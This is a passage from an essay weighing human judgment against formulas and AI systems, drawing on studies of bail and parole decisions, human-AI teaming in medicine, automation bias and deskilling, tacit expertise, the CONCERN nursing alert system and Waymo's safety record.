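The workers had the call itself and could look up the correct records, so they knew facts that should have been in the tool but weren't. Their overrides therefore don't show that they could predict better than a working formula. An automatic check of the inputs might catch many such faults in the data, but only if someone anticipated them. The workers had also learned to judge calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers trained after its arrival would do as well.

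Wrong and missing records also seem to explain many decisions that look arbitrary. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they built every simple decision tree that predicted the magistrate's decisions well from court data. Depending on the magistrate, 2% to 33% of decisions fit none of these trees. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of those decisions and traced every one to a data or form error, a charge outside the county, or a detail of the case missing from the data.

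This is the closest evidence here that judges often respond to facts outside a formula. The study compared the trees with the magistrates' decisions, not with what defendants did later, so it doesn't show that the magistrates were right to respond to those facts. Two magistrates with similar cases also reached the same decision only about 55% of the time, so a detail that one finds decisive may mean little to another.

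### How a recommendation changes the choice

Overrides also depend on who gets blamed for a mistake. Since June 2011, Kentucky has recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants with a low or moderate risk score. Most judges were already using the scores, so the main change was the recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones before and after the change. For defendants just below the high-risk line, the recommendation alone increased decisions without money bail by 30% to 40%.

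Albright argues that a recommendation protects the judge, because if a released defendant commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the policy. This would explain why judges changed their decisions even though the recommendation gave them no new information about the defendant. It also means that frequent agreement with a machine is weak evidence that people find it accurate.

Among defendants rated moderate risk, Kentucky's judges were more likely to use their remaining discretion to override the recommendation and set cash bail for Black defendants than for white ones. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson told The Intercept that judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black defendants. The overrides could reflect relevant facts that differ between the groups, but a court that defends them on that ground should be able to name those facts.

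Public pressure didn't improve the use of recommendations either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing a competitive election followed recommendations to jail high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterward, and misconduct hardly changed.

People sometimes barely respond to a score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models that were equally accurate but ranked applicants differently, with more than 70% of applicants falling in a different tenth of the ranking under each model. They then randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. Seeing the more favorable of the two scores did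 not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. This protected applicants from an arbitrary choice between models. But it also suggests the score gave officers little help in deciding whom to admit, though they may have used it to choose which files to read first.

### People working with AI

In most work with AI today, as in these arrangements, the machine suggests an answer and a person makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results use Hedges' $g$, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

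Together, people and AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$). The outcome depended mostly on which one that was:

| Comparison with the better of the two alone | Hedges' $g$ |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
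| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be chance) |

Two tasks from one of the studies show the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, and together they reached 69%, so the people must have overridden the AI mostly where it was right. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time, and together they reached 90%. The people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. That fits the arithmetic of overrides, which depends on both the reviewer's skill and the machine's error rate.

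The AI systems in these experiments are old. For tasks where today's models have overtaken people, the −0.54 row of the table applies, unless the way people and AI work together has also improved.

Feedback might improve it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the review and found that only 10 gave participants feedback on whether their answers were right. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases without practice, which gave people little chance to learn when the AI fails. With feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone ($g = 0.12$), and without it slightly worse ($-0.17$), though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

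The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 where people had feedback and a loss of 0.31 where they did not. Perhaps an explanation makes advice more convincing whether or not it's correct, and only feedback teaches people to tell the difference. But no experiment in the set randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies with and without feedback may have differed in other ways. Parole boards would also struggle to use the finding because they get little useful feedback.

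### Two trials with doctors

Two medical trials used the same written cases and scoring. The earlier one, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave half of its 50 physicians access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, in addition to their usual references. The score covered the diagnoses a doctor considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%.

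The later trial suggests that the setup was a large part of the problem, although many people took the earlier result as proof that doctors can't work well with AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested 70 clinicians with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. The clinician and the model each analyzed the case, and the model then wrote a comparison that listed agreements and disagreements and criticized each diagnosis. Clinicians who saw the model's analysis first averaged 85%, and those who wrote their own answer before revising it averaged 82%. The average with only ordinary references was 75%.

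These are useful gains, and doctors who used the model had fewer very low scores. Those who answered first were compared with their own first answers (the 75%), so part of their improvement may come from looking at the case again. After they consulted the model, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

The model alone averaged 87%, which did not differ significantly from either group. The new setup therefore brought doctors up to about the model's level, but there is no sign that doctors improved on the model. The written cases left out much of what a doctor contributes, because someone had already questioned and examined the patient.

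### Separate answers or shared ones

A formula can combine a person's answer with a machine's, so that neither has to overrule the other. According to Berger and colleagues, research has reliably found that statistical combinations of independent human and AI judgments do better than either alone. This is mechanical combination in Meehl's sense, with the expert's opinion as one input, as in the Wells score for lung clots.

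The gain comes from errors that cancel. Suppose a doctor and an AI each estimate a patient's risk with a typical error of 10 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two estimates has a typical error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2}}{2} \approx 7.1.$$

Now suppose the doctor sees the AI's estimate before settling on a final one, and their errors then correlate at .8. The typical error of the two estimates' average rises to 9.5, so most of the benefit of a second opinion is lost.

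Equal weights are a bad choice if one estimate is much worse. If the doctor's typical error is 20 points and the AI's is 10, a simple average of independent estimates has an error of 11.2, worse than the AI alone. Giving the AI's estimate four times the weight of the doctor's reduces the error to 8.9, better than either. But if their errors correlate at .5 or more, giving the doctor's estimate any positive weight in this example makes the result worse than the AI alone. An institution needs a record of past estimates from both to estimate the size of their errors and the correlation between them.

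Everett and colleagues found that language models also lose their independence after seeing a clinician's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's own list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. The clinician's diagnoses sometimes influenced the model even though the researchers had told it to ignore them. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore withhold the first one from the model as well as from the doctor.

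Independence isn't always worth protecting, though. In the same trial, clinicians who saw the model's analysis first scored about nine points higher on final diagnoses and next steps than those who answered first. If the model is usually right and a person makes the final decision, being swayed by it may help. Asking the person to answer first still leaves a record of what they would have done alone, which is the only way to tell whether their changes help.

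Averaging a formula's prediction with a person's doesn't work when the person knows a decisive fact. If a formula gives the professor a 90% chance of going to the movies and the doctor, who knows about the broken leg, says 5%, the average is about 48%, which is far too high. An interviewer's general impression can go into the formula with a tested weight, but a confirmed threat against a named person has to be able to stop a release by itself.

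### Over-reliance and lost skill

A person who never overrules a machine adds nothing to its accuracy. Automation bias is the habit of following a machine despite contrary evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish two kinds, missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it and acting on a wrong recommendation. They cite studies in which complex tasks and time pressure made over-reliance worse. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring a machine were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate, which is when they were most needed.

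Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence that judges over-relied on risk scores in the field studies they reviewed, and in Virginia the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time. This is only partly reassuring for AI agents, because judges can easily discount a risk score, which is a bare number about an uncertain future. An agent presents a recommendation with fluent reasons and a summary of the file, and a supervisor who reads only the summary can't notice what it leaves out. The hotline workers in Allegheny County could notice such omissions because they still looked at the records.

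A board could satisfy a legal duty of oversight and still check almost nothing if it approved an agent's recommendations as readily as Pennsylvania's parole board approved those of its interviewers.

Supervisors may also lose the skill they need to catch errors. Everett and colleagues list this among the dangers of medical AI, but their trial lasted only one hour per doctor and couldn't measure it. The best-known direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that had started using AI to find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centers introduced it and in 22.4% afterward.

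That is a large drop for experienced doctors within a few months. But the study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of it. It also measured a visual skill, and judgment about parole or diagnosis may not fade at the same rate. A doctor who finds fewer growths alone may still find more with the AI on. If so, the loss matters mainly when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

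A supervisor's job is to catch the machine's errors. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier table loses practice and catches 40% of errors instead of 80%, while still spoiling 5% of right answers. Review then helps only if the machine is wrong more than 11% of the time, up from about 6%. With a machine that is right in 940 of 1,000 cases, review would go from breaking even to a net loss of 23 correct answers. An institution can detect the decline by regularly giving supervisors old cases with known outcomes, some without the machine's answer and some with a wrong one.

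## Embodied judgment: what the claim says and what supports it

Overruling a machine helps only if the person has noticed something the machine missed. Defenders of embodied judgment think people can notice such things because they have bodies, experience and a stake in the outcome. Their position combines three separate claims: that experts perceive things they can't put into words, that no rulebook captures practical wisdom, and that good judgment requires the concern that comes from having something to lose. Each claim needs its own argument, and some have much better support than others.

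### Skill that experts can't explain

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that we know more than we can tell, and he called the knowledge we can't put into words tacit. For example, we can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how. His 1958 book *Personal Knowledge* works out the physical rule that cyclists follow to keep their balance. Hardly any cyclist knows the rule, and learning it wouldn't stop a beginner from falling off.

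The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used a similar idea against AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI programs at the time mostly worked with facts and rules that programmers had written down. Dreyfus thought that experts respond to whole situations without following rules, and that their bodies and needs make some features of a situation stand out. Applied to machines, the argument runs:

1. Experts rely on perception that they can't put into words.
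2. A machine can do only what someone has written down for it as rules.
3. So a machine can't match an expert's perception.

The first premise is often true, although patient questioning can turn some tacit knowledge into words. The second was a fair description of the programs Dreyfus criticized, but it is false of machine learning. A machine may be able to learn a skill even if nobody can write it down as a rule. Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, describe a manufacturer that checks car parts for faulty paint. A model trained on the company's thousands of labeled examples learns to tell good parts from bad ones without anyone stating how. Marx and colleagues would still have a person check the results when the factory introduces a new part, because the old examples may not cover it.

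Dreyfus later considered neural networks, which learn from examples, and argued that a network would generalize as people do only if it shared human needs and had a humanlike body. This argument is better than the original one because it concerns what a learner will treat as similar and doesn't depend on whether anyone can write the skill down. It can also be tested, and driving is a good way to do so.

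### Practical wisdom

Aristotle held that a courage lies between cowardice and recklessness, but no formula says where that point is for a particular soldier on a particular day. Seeing what a situation calls for takes practical wisdom, which people acquire through good habits and experience. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, apply this idea to AI, mainly in the military. A system is opaque if its users, and perhaps even its developers, can't tell how it gets from inputs to outputs. Their argument can be set out like this:

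1. The right decision often depends on features of a situation that no set of rules could list in advance.
2. People with good character and enough experience recognize those features.
3. An ability that nobody can codify can't be built into a machine.
4. So AI systems can't make these judgments, and people must.

One of their examples is a targeting system that correctly identifies an enemy soldier who is bathing or enjoying the sun. The soldier may be a lawful target, but a person looking at him might see a reason not to shoot.

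The first premise is hard to deny, since broken-leg cases show that rules have exceptions their makers didn't foresee. The second is an empirical claim. Wood and Rebera say that people are, or can become, extremely good at noticing what matters, but they don't compare people with machines. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, only about one judge in ten used discretion well enough to beat the algorithm. Judgment about whether to spare the bathing soldier is harder to test, because no recorded outcome would show who was right.

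The third premise has the same flaw as Dreyfus's original argument. Opaque systems are a counterexample, because they work even though nobody can write down the rules by which they do so. Wood and Rebera remark that if the human abilities were codifiable, someone would probably have coded them into the machines. Even if they are right, a machine might still acquire an ability that nobody has codified.

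They are right that developers can't train a targeting system on every factor that might matter. But no soldier has trained on every factor either, so we need to know how well each handles unfamiliar cases. A current language model could probably explain why someone might spare a bathing soldier, because philosophers have written about the case for decades. It doesn't follow that a targeting system would notice through a drone's camera that a soldier was bathing and hold its fire.

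### Something to lose

Patel and Weinbaum write that judgment involves understanding what it would mean to be wrong, which they think machines can't do. They don't spell out why this should make a machine's decisions worse. A fuller version of the argument might be:

1. People take care over serious decisions because a mistake would hurt them or someone they care about.
2. An AI system has nothing to lose and cares about no one.
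3. A decider without such concern will judge serious cases badly.
4. So AI systems will judge serious cases badly.

Some evidence supports the first premise. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein suggested that some professionals seem less prone to overconfidence, perhaps partly because it would put them at personal risk. They mention engineers and weather forecasters, who typically refuse to give opinions outside their field. But these professionals also get clear feedback, which could explain their caution just as well.

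Personal stakes can also make decisions worse. A parole board member may face public anger if a released prisoner kills someone, but will rarely hear about a prisoner who was held and would have done no harm. That gives the member a reason to hold too many people. Bail judges likewise became stricter just before competitive elections, with little effect on misconduct. A fire commander has better incentives, because the commander and the crew may be in the building if it collapses.

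The third premise is doubtful even if AI systems have no concern for anyone, since simple formulas predict well without it. Concern probably matters more when nobody has specified what to look for. A worried nurse checks on the patient again and may find something new, whereas a formula can't use new information until someone enters it. This is a reason to have people (or systems that keep checking) gather the facts, but it doesn't show that people should also combine them. Whether someone ought to be answerable for the outcome is a separate moral question.

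### Firefighters and nurses

Some of the best evidence for expert perception comes from Klein's research on firefighters. In a 1986 study, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco asked how commanders at a fire make good decisions with no time to compare their options. The researchers expected commanders to consider just two options, but most of the time commanders thought of only one. Commanders recognized the type of fire, thought of a plan that suited it, and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the plan, and they moved on to another only if they couldn't easily fix the first. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. Researchers later found the same pattern in military command and in the management of offshore oil installations.

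This method depends on patterns that commanders had learned over more than a decade. They could anticipate how flames would spread and notice signs that a house was about to collapse. Their example also addresses the complaint that the comparison studies gave experts a fixed list of outcomes to choose from. Fire commanders had to come up with the plan themselves, and their first idea was usually good enough.

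But the research doesn't show that commanders decide better than a formula, an AI system or some other method would, because nobody ran that comparison. Kahneman and Klein explain that researchers in this tradition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, who might say that a fire would have spread less if a certain captain had been there. Such opinions can only separate good commanders from mediocre ones.

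In 1993, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter reported a similar skill among nurses in intensive care units for newborns, who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how. The researchers then questioned them in detail about particular infants and identified a range of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and Crandall and Gamblian turned the cues into a training program for new nurses.

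The researchers put much of the nurses' expertise into words, although people often cite the nurses as proof that expertise is beyond words. The nurses noticed the cues before anyone had listed them, which no formula could have done. The interviews can show what nurses noticed in infants who turned out to be infected, but not how often the same cues worried them about healthy infants.

### Doctors' gut feelings

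*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, a Belgian study by Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, did count the false alarms. It covered 3,890 children whom general practitioners and community pediatricians had seen for a recent illness. After each consultation, the doctor recorded whether the examination and history suggested a serious illness, and also any gut feeling that something was wrong, even if the doctor did not know why.

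The doctors judged that 3,369 of the children were not seriously ill, but six of these later went to the hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had a gut feeling about two of the six and 44 of the others. A gut feeling was therefore 25.5 times as common among the children with a serious infection as among the rest, which makes it a very strong warning sign, although with only six such children the plausible range is 7.9 to 82. But because serious infection was so rare in this group, only two of the 46 children who prompted a gut feeling had it, or about 4%.

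A gut feeling like this is a good reason to look again, but not to assume that the child is seriously ill. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend a full examination, advice from a more experienced clinician, and careful instructions to the parents about what to watch for. The burden of these steps is small compared with the harm of missing a case of meningitis. False alarms would do much more harm if a parole board held 46 prisoners for another year because two of them were dangerous.

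Doctors had gut feelings more often when children were drowsy, breathed abnormally or had had convulsions, and when parents said that this illness was different from earlier ones. A clerk could record all of these, but the recorded features explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings, so doctors may also have been responding to other things. More experienced doctors had fewer gut feelings that went against their own assessment, and their gut feelings were no more accurate than those of less experienced doctors. Van den Bruel and colleagues think that experienced doctors had come to treat the cues as part of an ordinary assessment.

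A larger English study was less encouraging. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) followed 8,394 children with a cough and a respiratory infection. Clinicians reported a gut feeling that something was wrong in 20% of cases. They prescribed antibiotics to 82% of these children and to 26% of the others. Within 30 days, 1.8% of the children who had prompted a gut feeling were admitted to hospital, compared with 0.7% of the rest. But after the researchers adjusted for recorded facts, such as age, wheezing and temperature, a gut feeling no longer predicted admission.

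In lens model terms, these clinicians' $C$ was close to zero. Their feelings reflected real signs of illness but added little to the signs already on the form. The Belgian result may differ because that study asked about a feeling that went against the doctor's own assessment. Turnbull and colleagues tried to approximate that conflict by looking only at gut feelings about children whose illness seemed mild, and still found no clear link with admission. But only 78 children were admitted in total, so the researchers could have missed a real effect.

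A smaller study of children with fever, *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, found that a feeling of reassurance was useful for ruling out a serious bacterial infection. A feeling that the child was seriously ill had limited value, especially when it came from a doctor still in training. The three studies support treating a gut feeling as a reason for another check, but not letting it outweigh recorded signs that have already been tested.

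### When to trust an intuition

Kahneman had reason to distrust such feelings. As a young officer in the Israeli army, he helped assess candidates for officer training. After watching and interviewing them, he felt sure that he knew how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but his feeling of certainty about the next candidate was as strong as ever. Klein, on the other hand, had spent his career with experts whose intuitions worked. The two expected to disagree and ended up agreeing on two conditions for skilled intuition:

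- The environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably indicate what will happen or which action will work.
- The person must have had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

The first condition allows for some luck. Even good poker players lose many hands, but better play wins more often over time. Quick feedback can mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and many of his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

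People can't reliably tell a skilled intuition from a faulty one, so feeling confident is not on the list. That is a problem for Wood and Rebera, who describe judgment as a limited resource and want a military commander to hand tasks to opaque systems when the commander senses that it is running out. A tired commander may be especially bad at judging how tired they are, so it would be safer to set limits on hours and workload in advance.

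A nurse's work in a newborn unit meets both conditions fairly well. Early signs of infection exist, and within hours or days the nurse learns whether the infant was ill. Over a few years, the nurse sees many sick and healthy infants. That experience is a good reason to act on the nurse's worry before the laboratory confirms it, but not to trust the same nurse's guess about how the child will do at school. Kahneman and Klein call this mix of skilled and unskilled judgment in one person "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal in most professions.

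A parole board meets neither condition. The cues are weak, and feedback comes late, or never comes for prisoners the board doesn't release. Board members may become skilled at running interviews or spotting gaps in a file, where they can quickly find out whether they were right. But there is little reason to expect years on the board to teach them who will reoffend, and the Pennsylvania interviewers' ratings suggest that theirs hadn't.

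Diplomats get quick feedback on some of their judgments but not on others. In a long negotiation, a diplomat may guess that the other side will accept a new wording and find out the next morning. After many such guesses, their sense of how the other side will react could be very valuable. There is less reason to trust their prediction of whether a treaty will still hold in ten years. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, in which highly educated experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Diplomats can also learn the wrong lesson from quick feedback. If the other side makes a concession after a threat, the diplomat may credit the threat even if the other side had already decided to give way.

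The two conditions also help explain why formulas did so well in the 136 studies. According to Kahneman and Klein, most of those tasks had weak or noisy cues, and a formula's consistency is a large advantage in such tasks. So we can learn little from the studies about how a formula would do against a fire commander. But the conditions only indicate when an intuition is likely to be good, not whether it will be better than a machine's judgment. A machine also needs many similar cases with quick, clear outcomes to learn. It may therefore be able to acquire the same skill where an expert's intuition is most reliable, provided it can get the same cues.

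### Nurses who perceive and a machine that combines

A hospital system called CONCERN gets some of those cues from nurses without asking them to explain anything. When nurses are worried about a patient, they take measurements more often and at unusual times, and they add comments to the record. CONCERN uses these charting patterns to calculate an hourly risk score that doctors and nurses can see. Its developers had noticed that other staff rarely read the nurses' comments.

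A randomized trial compared hospital units using CONCERN with units giving their usual care, across more than 60,000 stays in four hospitals. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the system detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* reports a 35.6% lower risk of death, an 11.2% shorter stay and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%.

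Transfers rose even though the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed them among the bad outcomes the system was supposed to reduce. Since deaths fell, the most likely explanation is that patients who needed intensive care got there sooner. Transferring more patients would also be a sensible response to the system's false alarms, since an unnecessary transfer usually does less harm than a late one, although it uses up scarce beds.

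This is strong evidence for the division of labor that Meehl's distinction suggests, in which people gather the facts and a machine combines them. The trial compared the whole system with usual care, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the calculation. Some of it may have come from telling doctors that a nurse was worried, and a hospital might get part of that benefit by giving nurses a button to alert doctors.

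*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much nurses' charting patterns add to predictions of cardiac arrest or death 12 hours ahead. The models were scored with the F-measure, which is high only if a model catches most of the cases and most of its alarms are correct. Clinical data such as vital signs scored 0.16, charting patterns scored 0.19, and the two together scored 0.25. The nurses had evidently noticed something that was not in the clinical data. Even the best score is low, equal to what a model would get if it caught a quarter of the cases and raised three false alarms for every correct one.

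CONCERN supports the claim about skilled perception and counts against the idea that only people can use what such perception reveals. The machine could learn from what nurses did because they were worried, so nobody had to put the worry into words. The system still depends on nurses visiting patients and deciding for themselves when to check again. If a hospital cut those visits because a machine was monitoring patients, or made every nurse chart on a fixed schedule, much of the signal would disappear.

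### Driving as the hard test

Driving should be a strong case for embodied judgment. Drivers rely on perception and reflexes that they can't fully describe, and a mistake can kill them. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart used drivers to illustrate how people progress from following rules to expert intuition. If this kind of skill requires a human body or something to lose, self-driving cars should drive worse than people.

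On average, driverless cars seem to be much safer than human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analyzed more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Regardless of who was at fault, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance, about 185 instead of 1,030. They were in 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, about 3 instead of 58.

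Waymo produced these figures itself, but independent evidence is consistent with them. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of the company's driverless miles from 2021 through 2024. The institute found that the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets, although they had more in Austin.

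These results are good evidence against the claim that safe driving requires a human body or a fear of being hurt. They don't show that a machine needs no body at all, because a Waymo car's skill depends on its sensors and its movement through the streets. Dreyfus could fairly say that such a car is quite different from a computer reasoning over written facts. But the car has learned enough about what matters on a road to avoid most of the crashes that people have, even though it has no human needs.

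The evidence from rare cases is less reassuring. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit at the construction site. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the company then also paused freeway rides in its other markets, and that this was its second freeway halt of the year.

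Most human drivers would understand at once that the officers wanted everyone to stay behind them. This looks like the kind of failure that Dreyfus, as well as Wood and Rebera, would predict: a system that handles ordinary traffic very well misunderstands an unusual scene. If the three cars run the same software, it is also unsurprising that they all entered the same closure. Human drivers make mistakes at closures too, but they don't all have the same blind spots. Shared software also means that a single update can correct the whole fleet.

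An excellent average can hide a weakness like this. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 involves a closure or a police stop, and that on those miles a driverless car is 50 times as likely as a human driver to cause an injury. If it has 82% fewer injury crashes everywhere else, it still has about 81.5% fewer overall. The average is also less informative about freeways than about city streets, because the human figures were for surface streets, according to an earlier version of Waymo's data page.

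The freeway incidents don't show that people would have done better overall, or even at closures. Human drivers also enter work zones by mistake, and the regulator's announcement didn't compare their rate with the cars' rate. Someone choosing a ride across a city should give more weight to the 82% than to a video of a car passing the police, but judging whether the cars are ready for freeways requires evidence from freeways, including the construction sites.

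## Ambiguity, novelty and high stakes are different problems

The freeway closures were hard for Waymo's cars because they were unusual. People who want humans to make "ambiguous, high-stakes" decisions usually have other difficulties in mind as well. Baylor University's *AI and Human Judgment* (2026), which sets out the views of the entrepreneurship professor Peter Klein (not the Gary Klein who studied firefighters), calls for human discernment "when rules are incomplete, values conflict and stakes are high". At least four conditions can make a decision hard, and a parole case can have any one of them without the others:

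- Facts are missing. The prison has lost the prisoner's disciplinary record.
- People disagree about what counts as a good outcome. Two board members accept the same risk estimate but not the same risk.
- The situation is unlike past cases. A new drug has reached the prisoner's home town, and nobody knows how it affects reoffending.
- A mistake would be very costly or impossible to undo. The prisoner once tried to kill a former partner.

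These conditions need different remedies, so we can't conclude that a person should make a decision just because it is hard.

### Missing facts

When a record is lost, nobody working from the same file can use it. Suppose that 40% of prisoners have a recent rule violation, and that 40% of those prisoners fail on parole, compared with 15% of the rest. The overall failure rate is then 25%, which is also the best estimate for a prisoner whose record is lost. An interviewer who treats a missing record as a clean one will estimate 15% and get a worse average Brier score (0.198 against 0.188).

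The interviewer can beat 25% only with information from outside the file, not through a talent for coping with uncertainty. If anything, files with little information should favor a formula, because the less anyone knows about a case, the closer the best forecast is to the base rate, which people tend to neglect.

But a formula can't look for the record. Suppose the board considers a failed release as bad as four needless years in prison, so it holds anyone whose risk of failure is above 20%. Without records, it holds all 100 prisoners for another year, 75 of them needlessly. With records, it releases the 60 who have no violations, of whom 9 fail, and holds the other 40, of whom 24 would have succeeded. The harm falls from 75 needless years to the equivalent of $9 \times 4 + 24 = 60$. The records are worth getting unless the search does more harm than 15 needless years in prison per 100 prisoners.

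When facts are missing, whoever can get them is therefore better placed to decide, whether that is a person or an AI agent. The hotline workers in Allegheny County did this well when their tool had the wrong data. A fixed rule can also help by forbidding any decision until the record arrives.

### Disputed goals

Finding the record won't help a board whose members disagree about how much risk to accept, because no prediction can settle that disagreement. Suppose the highest risks its five members would accept are 33%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 5%. If they all put a prisoner's risk at 15%, three would release him and two would not.

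Leaving the case to human judgment doesn't settle the dispute either. If three of the five members hear each case, this prisoner will go free under seven of the ten possible panels and stay in prison under the other three. A written threshold of 20% would give the same result as a vote of the full board, whichever members heard the case. Writing it down wouldn't make 20% the right number, but it would record the majority's choice where critics could see it.

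*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated judge of how well AI models report the news. Experts helped write the standards, and other experts applied them to sample answers. Where reasonable experts still disagreed fundamentally, a larger group decided, by majority vote if necessary. An AI system then learned to apply the results. It reached an F-measure of 0.86 against the experts' consensus on whether an answer was neutral.

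That is good agreement, and it suggests that a machine can apply a decision once people have made one. The agreement doesn't show that the decision is right. Goldfarb and colleagues call expert judgment irreplaceable, but at this point their method decides by vote, and a vote among scholars and journalists has no obvious authority over readers who would have voted differently.

Peter Klein draws a related distinction between derived judgment, which works within goals that others have set, and original judgment, which sets the goals. He thinks AI excels at the first and can't do the second. The second claim is doubtful if it means that a language model can't propose a goal and argue for it. But a proposal doesn't settle a dispute, whether it comes from a person or a model. Disputed goals are a reason for people to choose the standard, and often to apply it with a fixed rule. Someone also has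 to reconsider the standard when a case comes up that its makers didn't foresee.

### Situations unlike past cases

The economist Frank Knight gave the standard account of novelty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He distinguished risk, where we can calculate probabilities, from uncertainty, where we can't. An insurer can calculate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but an entirely new kind of business has no past cases to count. Peter Klein concludes that human judgment is indispensable under Knight's uncertainty. But it doesn't follow that people can sense odds that nobody can calculate.

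Tetlock's study of expert forecasts, which ran for almost 20 years, is the best-known test of whether they can. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government gaining strength, losing it or staying about the same, and that experts rated how likely each was from 0 to 10.

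Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than simple formulas that always predicted more of the same. Some experts did clearly better than others. But in a master class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that hardly anyone does much better than chance when forecasting five years ahead, and that those who do don't beat simple extrapolation.

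These results are strong evidence against trusting an expert's long-range forecast, but they don't show that extrapolation handles novelty well. Suppose things stay the same in 80 of 100 cases. Always predicting no change is right 80 times but misses all 20 changes. An expert who predicts 20 changes and is right about 8 of them gets only 76 cases right, but warns of 8 changes that extrapolation cannot predict. Whether those warnings are worth 12 false alarms depends on how harmful it is to be caught unprepared. Most of Tetlock's questions also concerned familiar kinds of events, such as elections and economic growth, so even his study is only indirect evidence about situations without precedent.

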